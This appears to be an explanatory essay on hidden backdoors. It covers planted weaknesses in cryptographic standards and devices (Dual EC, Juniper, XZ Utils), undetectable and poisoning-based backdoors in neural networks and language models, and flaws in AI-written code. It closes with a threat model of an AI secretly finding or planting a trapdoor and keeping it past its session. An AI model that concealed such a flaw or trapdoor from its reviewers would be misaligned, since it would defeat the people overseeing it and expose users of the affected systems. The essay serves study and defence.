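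An improvement of only about ten bits would cut the price of breaking a key a thousandfold, from $10 million to $10,000. Claude's attack on seven-round AES improved on the previous one by almost that much. At $10,000 a key, the early mining rewards would be worth stealing. If all 1.7 million pay-to-public-key bitcoins were in addresses holding 50 each, a thief would have to break 34,000 keys to take them all. That would cost $340 billion at the higher price, for coins worth about $70 billion. At the lower price it would cost $340 million, and the thief would make money even if the theft drove bitcoin's price down by 99%.

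Finding a key in time to win the ten-minute race would take 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, instead of 1,200 gigawatts. Only a government or a very large company could attempt it, because the attacker would also need enough chips to use all that power at once. But even carefully hidden bitcoin would no longer be safe to spend.

Most bank customers would still not be worth $10,000 each to a thief, who could rarely withdraw that much before the bank noticed. A bank's website key would be worth that price, because buying it would let a criminal gang impersonate the bank to thousands of customers. Banks would then have to catch many small frauds at once, which is harder than stopping a few enormous transfers.

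## How people have built backdoors into ciphers and standards

An attacker who cannot find a weakness may be able to plant one if she helps to design a cipher, write a standard or build a device. Keeping it to herself is hard, because anyone who finds an ordinary flaw can use it. The best-known backdoor that solved this problem was in a random number generator that NIST recommended from 2006 to 2013.

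### The generator with two points

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) supplies the random numbers that programs turn into keys and nonces. It works on an elliptic curve such as P-256, and the standard lists two points on that curve, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. To produce output, it calculates the point sQ, drops the first 16 bits of the 256-bit x-coordinate and releases the rest. It then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

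An outsider who sees an output knows most of the x-coordinate of sQ, but getting s from it means solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. However, every point on P-256 is a multiple of every other, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply the point behind an output by it:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and from that she can calculate every later output. She never needs to find s.

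A small example uses the curve with 19 elements and starting point G = (5, 1), with P = G and Q = 5G = (9, 16). The planter knows that d is 4, because 4Q = 20G = G = P. Suppose the state is 6. The generator calculates 6Q = 30G = 11G = (13, 10) and outputs 13. It then calculates 6P = (16, 13), so its new state is 16. The planter sees only the 13. Two points have that x-coordinate, (13, 7) and (13, 10), and multiplying either by 4 gives a point whose x-coordinate is 16, so she knows the new state and can predict that the next output will be 3.

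On P-256 she must also guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 2^16, or 65,536, attempts. About half the guesses match no point on the curve, and the next two bytes of output rule out nearly all the others. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described this attack at a conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they tested it with their own Q, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time. They complained that nobody outside knew how the designers had chosen Q or whether the designers knew d, but they did not accuse NIST of planting anything.

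The attack also works on real connections, because TLS sends some random values unencrypted and uses others as secrets. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests in which they and other researchers put their own Q into several TLS libraries. With 16 processors, they needed less than three seconds to break a connection made by one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library. Breaking a connection made by Microsoft's library took up to about three hours.

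### From warning to withdrawal

The NSA designed Dual EC, although the published standard named only NIST staff. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate d from it immediately. He added that a public procedure could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

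NIST published the standard in June 2006. It let users generate their own points but advised against it, and products that used such points could not get the government's security certification. In the first version, a program that mixed in fresh data with each request often blocked the attack by accident. A revision in March 2007 added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better.

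After the 2007 warning, NIST kept Dual EC and wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, and BSAFE used it by default. Cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use a generator that was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and produced slightly biased numbers.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in the Dual EC random number generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013 and dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It formally removed the generator in 2015 (Barker,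 Feldman and Witte, 2015).

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose such a slow generator. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security, or with the rule that denied certification to products that used other points. Nobody has published d, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA kept it, but the documents make a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely explanation.

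### The intruder who changed the lock

Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in 2008. These devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own Q and said Dual EC's output only fed a second, safer generator, so no attacker would see it.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found that the second generator never ran because a counter that should have started it was already at its final value. The device therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an attacker enough output to recover the state. The researchers bought a device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic.

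In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder needed to change only that number and the expected result of a self-test. Juniper then distributed the new Q in official releases until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code. Nobody could have detected the change by testing the random numbers, because they look equally random with either Q.

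Juniper first restored its original Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results. It has never explained how it chose the original Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could read the traffic before 2012. The intruder's identity is unknown.

Finding d from P and Q is a discrete logarithm problem on P-256. If the rumours about that curve are right, a government could now calculate d for the NSA's Q or for either of Juniper's, and each calculation would take as much work as breaking one key. It could then decrypt old recordings of traffic that used that Q.

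### Devices that leak their own keys

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described a more general way to build an exclusive backdoor. They called the subject kleptography, the use of cryptography to steal secrets from other cryptography. They showed that a device can follow a public specification, produce output that looks normal, and still leak its keys to whoever built it.

A crude backdoor would start a device's random number generator from a fixed secret value. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* explains that anyone who takes the device apart can find this value and calculate the keys too. Young and Yung solved this problem by storing in the device only the public key of whoever planted the backdoor.

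The Diffie-Hellman example with the public numbers 23 and 5 shows a simplified form of one such attack. The planter's private key is 7, and the device contains her public key, 17, which is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23. For its first connection, the device picks the secret exponent 6 at random and sends 8, as an honest device would. It also raises 17 to the power 6, gets the remainder 12, and uses 12 instead of a random number as its secret exponent for the second connection. The planter sees the 8 on the network, raises it to the power 7, and also gets the remainder 12, so she can decrypt the second connection. A real backdoored device would hash the shared value first so that the new exponent looked random.

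Tests of the device's output alone show nothing wrong. Anyone who reads its code can find the 17 and prove that there is a backdoor, but they need the planter's 7 to use it. Dual EC works in much the same way, with Q as the public key and d as the private one.

The attack can work in published code as well as in sealed chips, because few people read such code carefully. *Malicious Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 2005) cites an open-source signature program with a mistake that let anyone calculate the key from a single signature. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) reports that other researchers had shown a year earlier that similar attacks work on randomised encryption in general, not just on key exchange.

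### A prime with a hidden recipe

The original Diffie-Hellman method needs a large prime number, and many servers use the same one. In 2015, 37% of the million most popular websites supported one particular 1024-bit prime.

The best known attack, the number field sieve, starts from two polynomials that share a root when you keep only remainders after division by the prime. The attacker searches for inputs at which the values of both polynomials have only small prime factors. These inputs are much easier to find if the polynomials have small coefficients, but most primes don't have a suitable pair with coefficients that small. Someone planting a backdoor can get around this by first choosing polynomials with small coefficients and then calculating the prime from them.

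In a tiny example, she might choose the coefficients 2, 3 and 5 and the numbers 8 and 7, and calculate 2×8² + 3×8×7 + 5×7² = 541, which is prime. She would publish 541 and keep the other five numbers secret. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, used seven small coefficients and two 51-digit numbers to make a 1024-bit prime. This took 12 hours of work for a single processor core.

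They then used the hidden polynomials to attack the prime. The preparation took about 400 core-years, spread over two months on university computers. After that, they could find the secret exponent behind a key share in 80 minutes. The same preparation works against everyone who uses that prime. Without the polynomials, an attacker would probably need special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

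A backdoored prime can look random to an inspector. To find the hidden coefficients used to build it, she would have to try more than 2^80 sets, which would take longer than attacking the prime by ordinary means. Fried and colleagues checked about 2.1 million primes in use for carelessly hidden coefficients. They found only a few primes with a special form, which was obvious anyway. Their search would have missed a well-hidden backdoor.

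Cryptographers debated this danger in 1992, when most members of a conference panel thought such a trapdoor would be hard to hide. That was reasonable for the 512-bit primes of the time, but not for longer ones. The same attack on a 2048-bit prime, the minimum size NIST now requires, would take about 6.4 billion core-years. Nobody can do that yet, but it is far less work than breaking a 2048-bit prime should require.

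### Hash functions and ciphers with secret weaknesses

The hash function SHA-1 uses four fixed 32-bit constants. *Malicious Hashing* (Albertini, Aumasson and colleagues, 2014) showed that a designer who can change these constants can choose them together with two messages that hash to the same value. On average, the modified versions changed only 40 of the constants' 128 bits.

The researchers used the collisions to make pairs of working files with the same digest. Both files can contain a harmless program and a harmful one, with a small difference near the start determining which one runs. If a customer approves and signs the file that runs the harmless program, the signature is also valid for the file that runs the harmful one. Standard SHA-1 isn't affected, because an attacker can't change its constants. The risk is in closed products such as pay-TV boxes and game consoles, whose makers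 sometimes customise standard algorithms.

An inspector can see that the constants are unusual, but a company that customises its algorithms expects them to be. To prove there is a backdoor, the inspector would have to find a collision or wait for whoever planted it to use one. Aumasson observed in an earlier paper, *Eve's SHA3 candidate*, that a hash function's backdoor can be at least as hard to discover as the function is to break.

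Hiding a trapdoor in a cipher is harder. Vincent Rijmen, who later co-designed AES, and Bart Preneel tried in 1997 by hiding a statistical pattern in a cipher's S-boxes, but within a year other researchers found a way to uncover it.

In one trivial backdoor, the cipher hashes every message and, if the hash equals a fixed value, outputs the secret key instead of the encrypted message. Only the person who planted the backdoor knows a message with that hash, but anyone who reads the design can see what the check is for.

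*The MALICIOUS Framework* (Peyrin and Wang, 2020) describes a way to hide a backdoor in a cipher. Its example, LowMC-M, has an extra public input called a tweak, which changes how the cipher encrypts without changing the key. The designer first picks two secret tweaks and hashes each into a series of values, one for each round. If you encrypt two related messages under the two tweaks, the difference between them would normally become unpredictable when it reached the S-boxes. But LowMC-M's S-boxes act on only part of the block, and the designer chooses the mixing step in each round so that the tweaks cancel any difference in that part. The designer can therefore predict the difference through nearly every round and use the last rounds to recover the key.

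The mixing steps look random to an inspector, as they do in an honest version of the cipher. Even if she worked out the planned differences, she would still need to find two tweaks whose hashes differ in exactly the right way. That would take about 2^128 operations in the 128-bit version.

To use the backdoor in LowMC-M, whoever planted it must get the victim to encrypt chosen messages under the secret tweaks. Anyone who records those requests learns the tweaks and can use the backdoor too. LowMC-M also looks unlike the ciphers most companies use. In *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers* (2022), Beierle, Beyne and colleagues solved the second problem by building a similar backdoor into a cipher that uses the AES round function.

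GEA-1, a cipher that protected mobile phone data from the late 1990s, had a 64-bit key but only 40 bits of security, because two of its three internal registers could start in only 2^40 combinations instead of 2^64. When researchers tested about a million random versions of those two registers, none lost more than 9 bits, so GEA-1's loss of 24 bits was almost certainly deliberate. The likely reason was European limits on exporting strong encryption. GEA-1 had no trapdoor, so anyone who noticed the weakness could read the traffic.

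An unexplained pattern is weaker evidence of a backdoor. The cryptographer Léo Perrin found a strong mathematical structure in the S-box used by two Russian standards, the cipher Kuznyechik and the hash function Streebog. The designers had not disclosed this structure. As of 2020, nobody had found an attack that used it.

### Constants that anyone can check

Designers can reassure users that constants hide no backdoor by generating them with a public rule. Constants made this way are called "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. Some standard Diffie-Hellman primes, for example, come from the digits of π or e. Designers can also hash a published starting value, called a seed, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

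Either method would have prevented the backdoors in Dual EC and in the 1024-bit prime. If Q comes from a hash, the designer has to solve a discrete logarithm problem to learn d, just like everyone else. By a rough count, the chance that a random 1024-bit prime fits a recipe like the one Fried and colleagues used is below one in 10^170, so a designer could not realistically find one by trying different seeds.

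A public rule gives much less protection if the designer knows of a secret weakness that affects a small share of all curves. She can try many seeds or rules and publish only one that leads to a weak curve. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the arithmetic. If a fraction ε of curves is weak and she can choose among N of them, her chance of finding a weak one is

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is about Nε when that product is small. If one curve in a million is weak, a choice of 100,000 curves gives her about a 10% chance, and a choice of a million gives her 63%.

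The designer of an elliptic-curve standard can easily generate a million candidate curves and pick one with a weakness she secretly knows how to exploit. She can start from π, e or the square root of 2, use any of several hash functions, and format the input in different ways. Six such decisions with ten defensible options each give a million curves, and the public sees only the final rule. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) calculated that even the strict rules of Brainpool, a German-led standards group, left enough freedom to exploit a one-in-a-million weakness. To demonstrate this kind of freedom, they published plausible-looking curves with the digits BADA55 in one of their coefficients.

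Few people seem to check the rules that standards give for generating curves. The BADA55 Research Team noticed that in Brainpool's 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of one coefficient are also the first 24 of the next, and that the procedure in the standard does not produce the standard's own curves. Both problems came from a complicated way of choosing the inputs to the hash function. Neither is evidence of sabotage, but both were in a public standard that people were supposed to be able to verify.

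Nobody has shown that a designer cheated this way with any standard curve. To do so, a designer would have to know of a weakness that other experts had missed. The designers of Dual EC did not need to find such a weakness, because they could choose Q freely.

### What successful backdoors needed

| Backdoor | What the planter chooses | What an inspector sees | Can the inspector find the secret? |
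|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | The point Q | Two ordinary points | Only by solving a discrete logarithm problem |
| Kleptographic device | The code or chip | Normal output, or a strange public key if she reads the code | No, unless she breaks the planter's key |
| Trapdoored prime | The prime | A random-looking prime | Only by trying over 2^80 sets of coefficients |
| Modified SHA-1 | Four constants | Unusual constants | Only by finding a collision |
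| LowMC-M | The mixing steps | Random-looking mixing steps | About 2^128 operations, or by watching the planter use it |

Of these backdoors, only the one in Dual EC, including Juniper's version, is known to have reached customers. Researchers built the others as demonstrations, though a well-made copy of one might never be discovered.

To plant a backdoor, someone first needs control over a choice that others will accept without being given a reason. The NSA had this control as the author of a standard, and an intruder gained it by breaking into Juniper. People who train neural networks also have it, and an AI system that writes cryptographic code might too.

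She also needs a secret that inspection can't reveal. Dual EC's mathematics kept d hidden, but that did not stop someone else from replacing Q. Checkoway and colleagues note that an intruder who wants to add a backdoor to a clean product must usually make large changes that someone may notice. Juniper had already made most of those changes itself.

Finally, whoever plants a backdoor needs users who don't check for it, or who don't act on what they find. The laboratory that certified Juniper's software didn't notice that the second generator never ran. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the Dual EC backdoor, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application in January 2005. The US Department of Defense reviewed the application and saw no need to keep it secret. The full text went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it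 until December 2013.

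## Backdoors in AI models and in the code they write

The designers of Dual EC needed other people to accept one unexplained number. A company that trains a neural network and hands it over is giving people millions or billions of unexplained numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Nobody expects the company to justify any particular weight, so it could hide a backdoor in the model. If the model writes software, the code it writes might contain a backdoor too.

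### A signature check inside a model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, and secretly sells this service to applicants.

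To build such a model, the company first trains an ordinary one, h, with no backdoor. It then generates a pair of signature keys and adds the public key to the model, along with a routine for checking signatures. The new model reads every input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a block σ long enough to hold a signature. If σ is a valid signature on w and y together, the model gives whichever answer y specifies. Otherwise it gives the same answer as h.

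To get an application approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs w and y with its private key, and replaces σ with the signature. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits of the input. A loan form has little room for that, but a photograph with a million pixels has three million colour values, and nobody would notice if the last bit of 513 of them changed.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. The bank could try a trillion applications with no realistic chance of finding one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this black-box undetectability, because it holds against a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers.

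Someone who can read the weights may well find the signature check, but can't use it without the private key. Collecting inputs that the company has altered doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. With the backdoored cipher LowMC-M, however, anyone who recorded the requests made by the person who planted the backdoor could repeat the attack.

Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the same paper shows how to protect it by combining three copies of the network and outputting their majority answer. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. Here, changing any one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and training leaves every weight as it was. An owner who altered many weights at once could still damage the backdoor.

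### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser's group also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature models, simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Each feature in that layer takes an input x and calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. The product g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training decides only how much each feature counts towards the answer.

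The planter picks a secret list ω and chooses every g so that g·ω is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. To use the backdoor, she adds ω to the input. If g·x + b is 0.1 for one feature, that feature's value is about 0.81. If its g·ω is 2.5, adding ω raises the 0.1 to 2.6, and the value becomes about −0.81. Every other feature's value also changes sign, so the weighted total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

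To notice anything wrong, an inspector would have to discover that lists of seemingly ordinary random numbers follow a pattern along one unknown direction, ω. Detecting this pattern is a version of learning with errors, the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. The planter interferes only with the random numbers, so she can follow the agreed training method and use the agreed data, and a client who checks everything else will find nothing.

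This backdoor is much less exclusive to its planter than the signature check, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get ω. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without ω can manipulate the model more effectively than the planter can.

Their own construction works for deeper networks, as long as the first layer is a fixed random table that compresses the input and the later layers roughly preserve differences. Whoever plants the backdoor knows a secret z that the first layer shrinks to almost nothing. Adding z to an input changes it a great deal but barely affects the output, so the planter could make the model treat two quite different images as nearly identical. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could hardly tell the backdoored model from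 an honest one. Honest models also have such a z, so finding one would not prove that anybody planted it.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | What it assumes | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Testers who can only query the model | One-way functions exist, so secure signatures are possible | People who read the weights can make their own triggers |
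| Random features | Inspectors with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | An inspector may be able to detect the backdoor and find ω |
| Compressing first layer | Almost anyone, whatever their computing power | Lattice problems are hard, but only to keep others from using it | The backdoor stays hidden, but others can find triggers too |

The signature check needs only one-way functions, so it would work even in Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. But the planter has to pick a particular signature scheme. If she chose ECDSA on P-256, and the rumours that the curve has a secret weakness are right, a government that obtained the model's weights could calculate her private key. A tester without the weights couldn't do this, even knowing the weakness, for lack of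 the public key.

The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not undermine the random-feature proof, because it works only on structured lattices and the proof relies on lattices in general.

### Cryptographic backdoors in language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs for random features apply only to networks with a single layer of random weights from a known distribution. The proofs therefore do not cover models like those behind chatbots. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to modern image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees than Bogdanov's group offers for its narrower class of networks.

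*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers backdoors in language models. It uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can understand how it works. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. The backdoored model would also look like an honest model only if the honest models were obfuscated too, and a customer might reasonably question the obfuscation.

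In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used a more direct method, writing cryptographic operations into a language model's weights. Suppose a model hashes part of each prompt and misbehaves only if the result equals a stored value. An inspector who finds the stored value still can't work out which prompt triggers the misbehavior, because she would have to reverse the hash function. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no efficient attacker can trigger the backdoor that Draguns' group built, even with the weights, but an inspector may be able to detect it. That could be enough to protect a careful buyer, who would have good reason to reject a model containing an unexplained hash function.

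### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors from a model without first checking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The method uses a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last three digits, but someone has planted a wrong answer for 412. The user can still find the right answer without entering 412. They pick a random number, say 305, and run the program on 412 + 305 = 717 and on 305. The program returns 019 and 135. Subtracting gives −116, and adding 1,000, which doesn't change the remainder after division by 1,000, gives 884, the right answer for 412. If the planter has corrupted the answers for 1% of all inputs, each attempt succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a majority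 vote over several attempts makes an error very unlikely.

This works because the right answers follow a simple rule that connects different inputs. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. These defenses don't require access to the weights, but they rely on such a rule, and nobody knows of one for whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a piece of code is secure.

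Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study when a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger as it arrives. The attacker chooses an original function f, and an input x* is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with x*, and must say which.

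With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs for which the permitted functions can produce every combination of yes and no answers. She uses a small sample of the function's own answers to predict what its answer to the suspicious input should be, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a vote among the predictions. If the result differs from the function's actual answer, she rejects the input.

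With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, assuming that secure obfuscation and related tools exist. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so nobody can promise an efficient defence for all of them. The networks that companies actually train might be easier to defend. The attacker also has to accept a random trigger, which favours the defender. If the attacker could choose the trigger, hiding the backdoor would be too easy for the game to be interesting.

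### Planting a backdoor through training data

All the cryptographic constructions above require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. An outsider may be able to plant a simpler backdoor by publishing text that ends up in the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words or parts of words. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

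A larger training set therefore gives little protection, because the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages. But gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to weaken encryption in a way that reviewers would miss. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

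Clean data can also help create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The lists it produced contained no words. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had produced without the German instruction, the second copy answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

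They suggest a simple explanation in which the tendency to answer in German is a sum, a + b, where a is the part that training links to the number task and b is the part it links to the name. The poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so they fix only the total, and training puts most of it into a. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German influence, so they push a towards zero, and b has to account for the whole tendency.

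The effect also appeared with more harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a system prompt that encouraged cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. An auditor who tested a model trained only on the cheating examples would have underestimated the danger.

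Poisoning can affect what a model does as well as what it writes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent secretly use a software tool while giving the user the normal reply. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret key

Unlike a cryptographic backdoor, one planted through training examples can be learned by a defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model to recognise triggers by labelling training examples as "trigger" or "not trigger". If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the attacker's secret rule, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of her own can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's own training fails.

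Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a problem closely related to learning with errors.

The defender still has to obtain labelled triggers, which is often the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, as Draguns' group did, or tamper with the random numbers. So an outsider who only supplies labelled examples can plant a backdoor but can't protect it with a secret key.

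Defenders have also become better at finding backdoors of this simpler type. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-18 chance of passing all 13. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six cases where a model had learned to write insecure code.

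*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts similar to the trigger. For a model that misbehaved after a marker containing the word "deployment", it found phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger. The method would probably fail against a hash check like the one described above, because a prompt that differs from the trigger by one letter has a completely different hash.

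### How a human hid a backdoor in XZ Utils

A backdoor in ordinary software can use the same signature trick. XZ Utils is a free compression package that most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the volunteer who ran the project was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish new versions.

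In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. The harmful code was in compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions that started unpacking it appeared only in the release packages, not in the public code history, where reviewers would normally look.

On some Linux systems, the SSH login server indirectly loads XZ's library, even though XZ has nothing to do with remote logins. The backdoor exploited this to take over a function the server uses to check RSA keys. It ran an intruder's commands only if they came with a valid signature, which it checked against a public key in its own code. Experts who later analyzed the backdoor could read that key but could not use the backdoor without the matching private key.

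Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux and few of the stable versions that most servers run. A faster version of the same code might have gone unnoticed for years, because ordinary logins still worked. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

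Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust needed to publish that code. A programming assistant may get similar trust from the start if developers accept its code without careful review.

### Cryptographic mistakes in AI-written code

Such review is necessary even if nobody has planted a backdoor. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data or checking a certificate. Among the programs that compiled and used the required functions, 58.5% of those by Llama-3.3-70B and 36.6% of those by GPT-5.5 contained at least one security mistake. Typical mistakes include keys written into the code, predictable random numbers and certificate checks that accept any certificate. An earlier study using the same tasks found mistakes in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs. GPT-5.5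 ran with its reasoning switched off, so these figures may overstate the problem for newer models with reasoning switched on.

Asking a model for secure code doesn't reliably produce it. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 150 Python tasks, each in three versions: one encouraged a bad shortcut, one didn't mention security, and one spelled out good practice. The explicit instructions reduced some of the mistakes they targeted, but vulnerability rates remained high. The researchers used another AI model to find the flaws, which agreed with experts about 86% of the time.

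Broader surveys give similar figures but count cryptographic flaws together with other kinds. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* reports that the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 45% of its 2025 tests, which covered more than 100 models. The security consultancy IOActive (2026) judged 31.6% of nearly 20,000 code samples fully exploitable and listed cryptography among the areas where nearly all models consistently failed.

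Human programmers make the same mistakes. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites a study of 11,748 Android apps in which 88% misused at least one cryptographic function. An app contains much more code than a short test program, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But models learn from public code, and much of it is evidently unsafe to copy.

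### Telling a mistake from a backdoor

A key written into a program could be a careless shortcut or a deliberate backdoor. The code alone may not show which, but the pattern of mistakes gives some evidence. When Lu and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 descriptions of the known mistakes, they found none of them in the 1,016 valid programs it then wrote. The mistakes therefore look like bad habits that clear guidance can correct. Most of them would also make poor backdoors, because anyone who finds them can exploit them. A check that only one person can pass, as in the XZ backdoor, would be much stronger evidence of intent.

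A model with a hidden trigger could still pass such tests. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An auditor who correctly guessed the trigger could compare programs written with and without it. She would need about 210 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the mistake rate from 36.6% to 50%.

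Someone who controls a model might not even need to retrain it to make it write insecure code. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) compared the internal activity of five models on secure and insecure versions of the same programs. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's activity while it wrote code raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points. Subtracting the pattern might have the opposite effect, and the extra flaws would look like the mistakes models already make.

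As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system deliberately planting a cryptographic backdoor in deployed software. Researchers have trained models to insert flaws, but only in experiments. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that none exist, because reviewers who find a flaw in AI-written code usually assume it is a mistake and fix it without investigating how it got there.

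## Could an AI keep an access path to itself?

Suppose an AI system could get past some cryptography in current use, no human knew how, and the system or another copy of it could use that knowledge later. This could happen in two ways. The AI might find a flaw that nobody planted and not report it, or it might plant a trapdoor in a design, standard or program and keep the secret that opens it.

In both cases, five conditions would have to hold:

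- Ability: the AI can find the weakness or build the trapdoor.
- Opportunity: someone gives it enough computing time to search, or lets it make a choice that other people accept.
- Concealment: the people who review its work don't notice.
- Exclusivity: nobody else finds the same path or gets hold of the secret.
- Later use: the AI can still use the path after the session in which it found or built it has ended.

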